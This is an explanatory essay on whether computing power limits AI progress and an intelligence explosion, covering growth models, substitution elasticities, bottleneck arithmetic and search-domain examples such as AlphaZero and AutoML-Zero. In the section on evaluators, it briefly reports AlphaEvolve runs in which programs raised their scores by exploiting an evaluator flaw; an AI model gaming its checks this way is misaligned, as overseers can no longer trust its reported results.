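# Is progress in artificial intelligence limited mainly by computing power?

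## The question and the argument

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves at an ever faster rate until it far exceeds human ability. The idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes dated 1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good began by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and remarked that many people had since questioned it.

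AI companies now use their own systems for part of their research, and Good's idea now appears in forecasts. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes what he calls almost the default story of AI progress, in which each model is better than the last at building its successor, companies fully automate AI research, and a general superintelligence arrives shortly afterwards. Such forecasts rely on the exponential growth of computing power, on AI systems doing the research themselves, or on both. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which input to AI progress is scarce, and AI researchers disagree about that. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five. One interviewee named human time, and expected that limit to disappear once AI systems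 could do the research.

### Compute, algorithms and the feedback loop

Engineers count computing power, or compute, either as operations performed or as chips available. A company that develops AI divides its compute among three uses. Training compute goes into making a model. A learning procedure runs over data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas before the final training run, for instance by training a few dozen small models to see which of two learning procedures works better. Inference compute goes into running the finished model, whether to answer customers' questions or to do research.

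More compute and better algorithms can each make a model more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half the compute doubles efficiency. The paper uses the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By the paper's figures, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

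Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. Some writers reserve the term for cases where AI does all the work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it more broadly, including for cases where humans still do nearly everything and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, it has already begun. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithmic improvements that cut language model training time by 1 percent.

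In a simple version of the loop in Whitfill and Wu's model, a company has enough inference compute to run 10,000 copies of an AI system that can do a human researcher's job. The copies find an algorithm that halves the computation each of them needs, so the same chips can run 20,000 copies, which look for the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even complete automation of AI research need not produce an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the loop runs short of something the extra copies cannot supply. Good inferred that a loop like this must explode without ruling out these possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour, compute and all other outside inputs stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

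### Exponential and accelerating growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant. If AI capability, on some agreed scale, started at 1 and doubled every twelve months, it would reach 2 after one year, 4 after two years and 1,024 after ten. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten doublings, or in theory any larger number, would take slightly less than two years.

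This is hyperbolic growth, in which the curve rises towards infinity at a definite date. Growth can also accelerate more mildly. If the doubling times are 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on (twelve months divided by the number of the doubling), ten doublings take about 35 months, and growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite. Ord distinguishes these kinds of growth by how the rate of improvement depends on the current level of capability, *A*. If the rate is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to *A* raised to any fixed power above one, growth is hyperbolic. A narrow band of cases lies between the two, such as a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, where growth eventually outpaces any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He thinks a hyperbolic model can describe part of the climb well and stop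 fitting before the date at which its curve becomes infinite.

The difference matters because exponential growth can be slow. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) pointed out on its blog in 2018 that a savings account at 1 percent interest grows exponentially but doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) criticizes the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion. He calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. He contrasts this with a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

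In *Summary*, a précis of his paper in the online discussion below Harris (2024), Thorstad also distinguishes accelerated growth from accelerating growth. Growth that has jumped to a higher rate is accelerated, but it is accelerating only while the rate keeps rising. If AI assistance cut the doubling time of capability from twelve months to six and left it there, a thousandfold gain would take five years instead of ten. That would be an enormous change, but growth would still be exponential. A period of acceleration also doesn't guarantee further acceleration. Thorstad notes that a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of world population to infinity in 2026, whereas demographers now expect a plateau of around 11 billion by 2100.

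### The argument from search

Much research in AI consists of search, in which a method tries many candidates and keeps those that score well. A search domain is the set of candidates, together with how the method represents and scores them. An evaluator is the procedure that scores them. The domain is easy to state in the board game Go, because the rules fix the legal moves and determine who has won. To search for a new theory in physics or a new design for an AI system, someone first has to work out what the candidates are and how to recognise a good one.

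A search domain can always be made wide enough to contain the answer. For example, the 1,000-character texts in a 30-symbol alphabet presumably include some excellent ideas for AI research. But there are about 10^1477 such texts, and no computer will ever find the good ones by trying them in turn. A search domain is *feasible* if good candidates can be found in it with the compute, data and time available.

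Critics of the intelligence explosion have made an argument from this point, mostly in pieces. Put in order, it runs:

1. Progress in AI requires finding feasible search domains as well as searching faster in the domains that researchers already have.
2. Finding feasible search domains takes inputs other than compute, such as well-chosen problems, new methods and data about the world.
3. Those inputs do not grow exponentially, and neither compute nor AI labour can replace them.
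4. Where a process needs a slow input that nothing can replace, that input sets the pace of the whole.

Therefore exponential growth in compute does not by itself produce a rapid intelligence explosion.

The first premise comes from a worry that search within any one domain yields less and less. Yudkowsky, who was laying out rival positions and not stating his own, called the pessimistic case the "intelligence fizzle". It holds that most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy discoveries are made early, so an amount of work *w* brings a return of only log(*w*). With logarithms to base 2, a thousand units of work yield an improvement of about 10. Adding those 10 units to the original thousand and searching again raises the return only from 9.97 to 9.98, so reinvestment achieves practically nothing. Against this, Yudkowsky cited human evolution, which did not need ten times as long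 to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Even if the logarithm is right for a single domain, a better domain starts a new curve, so the argument depends on where new domains come from.

The second premise resembles an earlier argument in a forum essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which compares intelligence to a searchlight for things that nobody yet knows to look for. A brighter light helps, but an explosion would require its reach to grow faster than the distance between discoveries, and the essay finds no good reason to assume that it would. Salvaggio (2026) gives a more current version in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics by training them on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In his view, this does not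 imply that the models are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

The third premise is the most important and the easiest to attack. It claims both that the other inputs grow slowly and that nothing can replace them, and the argument needs both claims. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, another forum essay, applies the premise to data, arguing that without more data, exponential growth in compute and algorithms would produce today's models faster but would not make them better. An AI system that has seen only pictures of trees will make no progress in quantum physics, even with a hundred times the compute. The obvious reply is that researchers work around shortages. One commenter on Harris's summary objected to treating data, algorithms and compute as independent bottlenecks. A company that runs short of data can develop algorithms that learn from less,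 or use compute to generate more. If progress on algorithms stalls, it can add data and compute. If that holds generally, the slow input is replaceable and the fourth premise does not apply.

The fourth premise is close to arithmetic. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes speed up and the rest cannot. The whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Similarly, if AI can eliminate 90 days of work from a 100-day research project, the project still takes 10 days. This ceiling is high enough that a field reaching it would look explosive to anyone living through it, even though its growth would be accelerated in Thorstad's sense and no longer accelerating. The ceiling also rises whenever AI learns to do some of the remaining work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*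 (2026) accordingly treats cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour as separate channels, and concludes that efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by tasks that nobody has automated.

The conclusion applies only to compute "by itself" and does not rule out an explosion driven by AI systems that can find problems, methods and data on their own. Someone who expects such systems soon can accept the first, second and fourth premises and reject the third.

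### Two senses of "limited by compute"

People who say that AI progress is limited by compute may mean that more compute would help, or that more compute would be enough. The first claim can easily be true while the second is false. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum essay on the same debate, treats the rate at which an AI system improves itself as the product of two factors, the hardware available to it and the ease of finding further improvements. If the system doubles its hardware while the remaining improvements become half as easy to find, the rate stays the same. The extra hardware helped, since the rate would otherwise have halved, but it was not enough to make the system improve faster.

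The argument from search is only that compute would not be enough. This is consistent with AI companies wanting every chip they can buy, and with the company with the most chips making the most progress, since these facts show only that compute helps. Showing that compute is enough would require evidence that it, or the AI labour that runs on it, can also produce the other inputs.

### Experiments as the scarce input

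A second argument has the same form, but with compute as the slow input. It opposes the idea of a software-only explosion, in which better algorithms drive an intelligence explosion while the stock of chips stays fixed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study by the research organisation Forethought, defends that possibility. It concludes that if the feedback loop of AI improving AI software is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, the first systems that fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

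Whitfill and Wu's version of the objection is that AI research needs experimental compute as well as thinking. Ideas about training large models often fail, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which ones do. Suppose a company's chips allow 100 informative experiments a month. If better algorithms increase its AI researchers from 10,000 to a million, it can still run only 100 experiments a month. The additional researchers can put more thought into choosing experiments, designing them carefully and drawing conclusions from small ones. This helps somewhat, and people who believe in a software-only explosion think it helps a lot. Economists use the term "elasticity of substitution" for how easily one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as experiments. If it is low, total research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that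 a software-only explosion would then require each improvement to make later ones so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans could have set off the explosion unaided. They consider this fairly implausible.

A compute limit therefore supports the forecast that AI will advance as fast as companies can install chips, since more chips will mean more progress. But it counts against a sudden explosion in software, because that scenario holds the number of chips fixed, and only more chips would relieve the shortage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) made this second argument before the current debate. It argued that hardware and data, not algorithms, limit the growth of intelligence, and that an explosion through better algorithms was very unlikely. It suggested that regulators of computing hardware and data storage might matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

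Both arguments can be sound, though perhaps at different times. If inputs cannot replace each other at all, only the scarcest one limits progress at any given time, and once that shortage is relieved, another input becomes the limit. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) responds to seven possible limiting factors proposed by the futurist Anders Sandberg. Loosemore thought that the depth and speed of human thought would limit progress until an AI system could do the work of an AI research laboratory. After that, if Whitfill and Wu's objection is right, progress would have to wait for the experiments.

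## What it means for an input to limit progress

Amdahl's law in computer engineering, named after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl, describes the simplest case of the fourth premise, in which one slow input sets the pace. If a fraction *p* of a job can run on *N* processors at once and the rest has to run on a single one, the job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*). When *p* is nine-tenths, as in Thorstad's example, ten processors make the job 5.3 times faster, a hundred make it 9.2 times faster and a thousand 9.9 times, close to the limit of ten.

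Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job is fixed. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors often take on bigger jobs. A weather service with a thousand times as many processors may choose to produce a much finer forecast in the same hour rather than the old forecast in a few seconds. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both ideas to people who delegate work to AI agents. Extra agents let a team handle more routine problems in the same time, but they do not speed up a novel task, because everyone has to wait for one person to think. The paper assumes that people will keep doing the novel work, and its simulations only work out the consequences of that assumption. In terms of the argument from search, more agents can search a known domain more thoroughly, but Amdahl's law cannot settle whether they can also find a new one.

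### When one input can replace another

Economists use a more general formula, in which inputs can partly replace each other. It is called the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = (*a*·*L*^ρ + (1 − *a*)·*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output, which for AI research means the pace of progress. *L* and *K* are the amounts of two inputs, such as thinking and experimental compute, each as a multiple of its present level. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of *L*. If a company buys its inputs in the cheapest mix, *a* equals the share of its budget initially spent on *L*.

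The exponent ρ (rho), which cannot exceed 1, determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If σ is 0.5 and thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to experiments, the company will raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by 0.5 percent.

When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and output has a ceiling. As *L* grows without limit, the term *a*·*L*^ρ shrinks to zero and *Y* approaches (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ)·*K*. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes *L*^*a*·*K*^(1−*a*), which has no ceiling. The table shows output for equal weights (*a* = ½), with *K* fixed at 1 and output starting at 1.

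| ρ | σ | *L* × 10 | *L* × 1,000 | *L* × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.1 | 420 | 420,000 | none |

Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1 and *K* = 1, with *p* in place of *a* and *N* in place of *L*. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes the law as a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that the slowest components dominate.

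At ρ = −1, a bottleneck behaves as most people imagine it. A tenfold increase in thinking brings most of the possible benefit, and a millionfold increase brings hardly any more. At ρ = −0.2, there is still a bottleneck in the strict sense, since no amount of thinking can make research more than 32 times as fast. But a thousandfold increase makes it ten times as fast, enough to do a decade's work in a year. So the fourth premise is true whenever σ is below 1, but the existence of a limit gives little indication of how much research can speed up before approaching it.

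Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this point about AI research. It estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that scarce compute would probably not stop a software-only explosion in its early stages but might well do so later. What counts as "early" depends on how much the amount of thinking has increased. With a tenfold increase, the two ends of that range give almost the same result, but with a thousandfold increase the results already differ by a factor of three.

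Forethought also assumes equal weights throughout and treats the weight as less important than ρ, which understates the weight's effect. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if thinking has half the weight, 243 if it has two-thirds, and 100,000 if it has nine-tenths. How much a bottleneck matters therefore depends on the weights as well as σ.

Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary burst of this kind a "growth spurt". In their example, the computing power needed for a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If each process uses half the total at the start, the total can fall by at most half, however efficient the improved process becomes. During the spurt, progress may meet every test for self-sustaining acceleration. They think spurts are likely, since AI will probably help most with the parts of model training where checking an improvement takes few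 resources.

### Why the slow part takes over the budget

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why costs rise in sectors where productivity grows slowly. A nurse today does not treat many more patients in a day than one did decades ago, and a violinist does not play many more concerts. But hospitals and orchestras have to pay wages that compete with those in industries where output per worker has risen sharply. Their services therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if people keep wanting both, a growing share of spending goes to those services. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

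An input can limit progress within a single research project. Suppose a project needs $50,000 worth of programming and $50,000 worth of deciding what to test, and AI makes the programming a hundred times cheaper. The project now costs $50,500, of which 99 percent pays for deciding what to test. Another hundredfold improvement in programming would cut that cost by less than 1 percent.

Spending shares are therefore a useful guide to what limits progress. In Benjamin Jones's model, making research machines 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by 1 percent times the machines' share of research spending. That share is about a third in the United States if everything other than labour counts as machines. When ρ is negative, the share falls as the machines improve, so each further improvement speeds up progress less. At ρ = −1, even infinitely productive machines would make research only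 2.25 times as fast. If half of the machine spending goes to things that AI cannot replace, such as buildings and telescopes, research would be only 1.44 times as fast.

Another economist, Charles Jones, calls the slow parts "weak links". His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This example is close to the second premise of the argument from search, and the slow input is the choice of problem.

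Jones and Tonetti (2026) build this idea into a model of the economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, production requires every one of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3. Automation moves a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Improving the machines that do already automated tasks soon adds little, so lasting growth depends on automating more tasks.

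The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) that they achieved by 2023. The estimate depends on a measurement that they themselves call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. Those answers imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the minimum gap is only 0.1 points.

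Their evidence from computers is simpler and more convincing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have kept growing. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect with σ below 1.

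The ceiling formula also shows how much unlimited automation of part of the economy would raise GDP, with *a* as that part's share of GDP. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP in the United States, so infinite productivity in making software would raise GDP by only 2 percent at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI makes productivity infinite in cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP. The gain is about 18 percent at σ = 0.3, 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and 240 percent at σ = 0.75. There is a bottleneck in all three cases because σ is below 1, but the size of the gain depends heavily on σ.

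### Why the ceiling may be higher than it looks

Economists keep σ constant in this function for convenience, and they have little evidence that it stays constant over large changes. Forethought notes that the data behind most estimates cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by a factor of thousands or more. In the equal-weight example, doubling *L* raises output by 40 percent at ρ = −0.2 and by 41 percent at ρ = 0. Real data could hardly distinguish these two cases, yet output has a ceiling of 32 in the first and no ceiling in the second.

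Thinking might instead replace experiments easily at first and then hardly at all. Forethought offers a thought experiment in which infinitely many AI researchers simulate computational experiments by doing all the arithmetic in their heads, which it admits is impractical. With a fixed stock of chips it would also be self-defeating, because the AI researchers run on chips themselves and would need far more computation to imagine an experiment than to run it.

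Estimates from other industries put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, according to Forethought, which with equal weights means a ceiling between 2 and about 100. Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, has used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software-only explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Forethought replies that such estimates show what happens when a factory hires more workers of the same kind, whereas an explosion would also make the researchers smarter and faster. A washing machine factory also has no equivalent to running smaller experiments. These are good reasons to distrust these estimates for AI, though they don't provide better ones.

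Some estimates of ρ come from research. Benjamin Jones cites a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They found ρ below zero in each of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they covered, with a median of about −1. But they compared researchers, and thinking may replace experiments more or less easily than one researcher replaces another. Cunningham and colleagues describe the only attempt to estimate ρ for AI companies, by Whitfill and Wu, as inconclusive.

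Benjamin Jones also proposes an informal test, which is to ask whether progress exploded when an important research task became vastly easier. His computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. He concludes that ρ is low. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because speeding up a task with a small weight can help only a little at almost any negative ρ. If the calculations had a weight of 5 percent, doing them infinitely fast would speed up economics by only 29 percent even at ρ = −0.2.

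The most important objection is that people reorganise their work around whatever is scarce. A factory that doubles its workforce without buying machines may produce little more next year, but over time it can find methods that suit more workers. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is why ρ looks negative in the short run, while a value of about zero fits long-run growth quite well. Forethought adds that a large population of fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, in which case the bottleneck could be very brief.

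How much this matters depends on whether workers and money can move to the tasks that machines don't do. If machines with infinite productivity took over 95 percent of the tasks in an economy where people had done them all, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output at σ = 0.3. This assumes that no displaced workers join the people doing the remaining 5 percent. If they all could, each remaining task would have twenty times as many people and output would rise 72-fold. Benjamin Jones's figure of 2.25 assumes that a laboratory uses the money it saves on machines to hire more researchers at the same wage. If it could not hire any more, the limit would be 1.5.

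Reorganising therefore works well when the scarce input can be moved between tasks or when it is possible to buy more of it. In a software-only explosion, no more chips are for sale. Existing chips can still be moved between uses, but each chip used for experiments leaves one fewer for running AI researchers.

Forethought's last argument is that a bottleneck has to block every route to better AI. Researchers might learn from small experiments, design better experiments, or build better software around existing models, and only one of these has to work. If any route needs little experimental compute, researchers will shift to it. The constant-elasticity function can't represent this shift, because it describes a single way of doing research in which every input is necessary. But a new route helps only if it doesn't soon run into a shortage of its own, and many disagreements about AI research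 are over whether such routes exist.

### Scarce now and scarce later

An input is scarce now if a little more of it would noticeably raise output. It will stay scarce only if nobody can produce much more of it, find a substitute, or automate the work that needs it. Chips and experienced researchers are scarce today, but that is weak evidence that they will still be scarce once AI systems do most research tasks.

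*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for how much research human researchers can support as AI takes over more of the tasks. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and AI labour is unlimited, *L* human researchers can support at most *L*·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) research. At the paper's value of σ = 0.61, this ceiling rises about sixfold each time the share of tasks that only people can do falls by half. That share never reaches zero in the model, but an explosion is still possible if the ceiling rises fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Human researchers can therefore limit progress at every moment without stopping it from accelerating. Computing power becomes the new limit if AI learns more tasks without needing less compute to run, because a fixed stock of chips then has to cover more and more work.

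In Benjamin Jones's model, machines already do half of all research tasks, and the limit on research speed rises steeply as AI takes over more of the rest. At ρ = −1, superintelligent AI would make research at most 4 times as fast if it took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, and at most 225 times as fast if it took over nine-tenths. Much of the difference comes from the last few tasks, which are also the hardest to make predictions about.

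Jones and Tonetti compare three possible futures for such tasks. If people must always do 5 percent of them, output rises substantially, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth may or may not explode. In their simulation based on the history of all American business, the three futures look the same for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its previous trend. If machines instead improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

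Economists and forecasters who accept the weak-links argument can still disagree widely about timing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes Charles Jones's work to imply that AI will have only modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes and, mainly for that reason, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

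The simulations suggest that it may take decades to tell from growth figures alone whether a weak link is permanent. Anyone who claims that an input will stay scarce needs a specific reason why nobody will be able to produce more of it or do without it. How long the scarcity has to last to matter depends on the forecast. A three-year chip shortage could stop an explosion predicted to happen in six months, but it would barely affect a forecast for 2050.

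## Whether faster search can find its own search domain

The first premise of the argument from search is that AI progress requires new feasible search domains as well as faster search. The kissing number problem in geometry shows what a search domain contains. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In eleven dimensions it is unknown, but mathematicians have proved that it is at most 868 (Davis, 2025, *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*).

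Here the candidates are arrangements of spheres, and the evaluator checks that no two spheres overlap and then counts them. The representation is the form in which a method writes the candidates down. An arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions can be a list of 6,523 coordinates or a short program that calculates them. Changing one coordinate moves only one sphere, whereas changing one line of the program may move them all. Researchers can therefore change the search domain without changing the question, by choosing a different representation. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) found in *AlphaEvolve* that different representations work better for different problems. They suspect that programs which construct an answer directly suit highly symmetric solutions, because such programs tend to be short.

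### What exhaustive search gains from compute

The simplest search tries every candidate. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks *d* moves ahead, counting both players' moves, must examine about 35^*d* positions. With enough compute for *N* positions, it can look log *N* / log 35 moves ahead. If compute doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, which adds log 1,000 / log 35, or about 1.9 moves. In Go, with about 250 legal moves per position, the same increase adds about 1.25 moves.

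Chess programs do better than this by skipping a line of play as soon as they find one reply that refutes it. At its best, this shortcut cuts the number of positions to search to roughly its square root, so a thousandfold increase in compute adds nearly four moves of depth instead of two. Even so, depth still grows only linearly as compute grows exponentially.

### What makes a domain feasible

A combination lock with six dials has a million settings, and a thief may have to try them all. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit, 60 tries are enough. The number of settings is the same, but the thief can now tell when a guess is partly right.

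Neural networks give the same kind of help more precisely. Calculus yields a gradient, which shows how to adjust every number in the network to improve its score slightly. Computing the gradient and the score together takes about three times as much computation as the score alone. Without the gradient, finding the effect of each number in a model with a billion of them would take about a billion separate tests.

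In the many domains without a gradient, the success of a search depends heavily on how common good candidates are and how quickly the evaluator can score each one. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured both in *AutoML-Zero*, which searched for complete learning algorithms among programs built from elementary mathematical operations. Even for fitting a straight line to data, only about one program in ten million did better than a standard method, and for some other trivial tasks good programs were as rare as one in 10^12. But the evaluator could test up to 10,000 programs a second on one processor core. At that speed, a thousand cores can test 10^12 programs in little more than a day, whereas they would need more than 100,000 years if each test took an hour.

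Besides taking little compute, an evaluator has to give high scores to the results researchers want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) describes AlphaEvolve runs in which programs raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator handled incorrectly. More compute makes this problem worse because a faster search will find such flaws sooner.

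Knowledge of the domain can also rule out most candidates before anyone tests them. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of programs from a small language model, whereas AlphaEvolve uses larger models and needs only thousands. Davis, who is otherwise sceptical of AlphaEvolve, calls this a remarkable improvement and would like to know what caused it. A plausible explanation is that larger models have learned more about which changes to a program make sense.

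### What mathematics rules out

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems for search. They averaged the performance of search methods over every possible way of scoring a finite set of candidates, weighting each way equally. On this average, any two methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well after the same number of tests, even if one always moves towards better candidates and the other towards worse ones.

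For example, if three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. If the first candidate scores 1, four assignments remain. The second candidate scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so testing the first gives no information about the second.

Real problems are different because their scores have patterns. A million candidates with scores of 0 or 1 allow 2^1,000,000 assignments, and programs of up to 10,000 bits, about a page of code, can produce fewer than 2^10,001 of them. Almost every assignment in Wolpert and Macready's average is therefore noise that nobody could write down as an evaluator. The theorems prove that a search method needs assumptions that fit its domain, but not that people have to supply those assumptions or that no single method can work well on all the problems people care about.

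Another mathematical objection uses computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. As Gwern describes the objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are so hard that any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals and gain only slightly more by doing so, and the long-term consequences would be small.

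Gwern disputes every step of this argument. The proofs of hardness usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, even 20 cities allow about 60 quadrillion routes. Yet researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and for 1.9 million cities they have a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Two agents facing the same steep growth in difficulty are also not necessarily nearly equal. One may have hardware and code that run thousands of times faster, it can acquire more hardware, and small advantages can compound.

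The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied the objection to the intelligence explosion. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. But this calculation assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can build only a machine of intelligence 1, although the team in the example built one of intelligence 2. In a later version, Naam started from a team that can build a machine of intelligence 2, and the successive machines then have intelligence 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, approaching 4.

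Even this ceiling applies only if each machine starts its design from scratch. If the machines build on earlier work, the same square law implies that intelligence rises without limit, though at a constant rate rather than an explosive one.

Gwern's answer refutes the claim that hard problems cap intelligence at about the human level. The chess arithmetic still holds, because exhaustive search does gain very little from compute. Some of the workarounds Gwern lists also support the first premise, because in them someone made progress by finding a better domain. For example, accepting an approximate route changes the evaluator, and painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots can always locate themselves replaces a hard vision problem with an easy one.

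### Who supplied the domain

**AlphaZero**, a DeepMind system first described in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In chess it trained for nine hours on 44 million games, generated with 5,000 of Google's AI chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. By the arithmetic above, that thousandfold advantage is worth two to four moves of depth, but AlphaZero more than made up for it by judging positions better.

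AlphaZero learned that judgement without human games or advice, but its developers gave it the rules, which defined the search domain. Its successor MuZero (2019) learned to predict the consequences of moves without using the rules in its planning, and played about as well. People still chose the games, and the results still provided the score.

In neural architecture search, the candidates are ways of connecting the parts of a neural network, and the evaluator trains each network and measures its accuracy on images not used in training. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le tested 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics chips at a time. The best network misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. That was about the same error rate as the best networks designed by people.

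Real and colleagues note that such searches use layers designed by experts as building blocks. These domains contain so many good networks that advanced search methods are often only slightly better than picking networks at random, so most of the networks' quality comes from the experts' design. Improving the domain also quickly reduced the compute that searches needed. Within two years, according to Real and colleagues, comparable experiments went from needing hundreds of graphics chips to just one, a saving equivalent to about eight doublings of compute. One well-known improvement replaced the choice between layers with an adjustable mixture of them, which gave the search a gradient to follow.

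Real and colleagues designed AutoML-Zero to remove this dependence on experts. They allowed 65 operations, chosen because people typically learn them by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts. The search started from empty programs. It repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program. The evaluator trained each program to tell two kinds of CIFAR-10 image apart and measured its accuracy.

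In the main experiments, the search used about 10,000 processor cores for five days. The best program reached 84.1 percent accuracy on the full-size images, compared with 82.2 percent for a simple human-designed neural network and 77.7 percent for an even simpler method. The search also rediscovered several techniques that had taken researchers years to develop, such as averaging a network's weights over the course of training.

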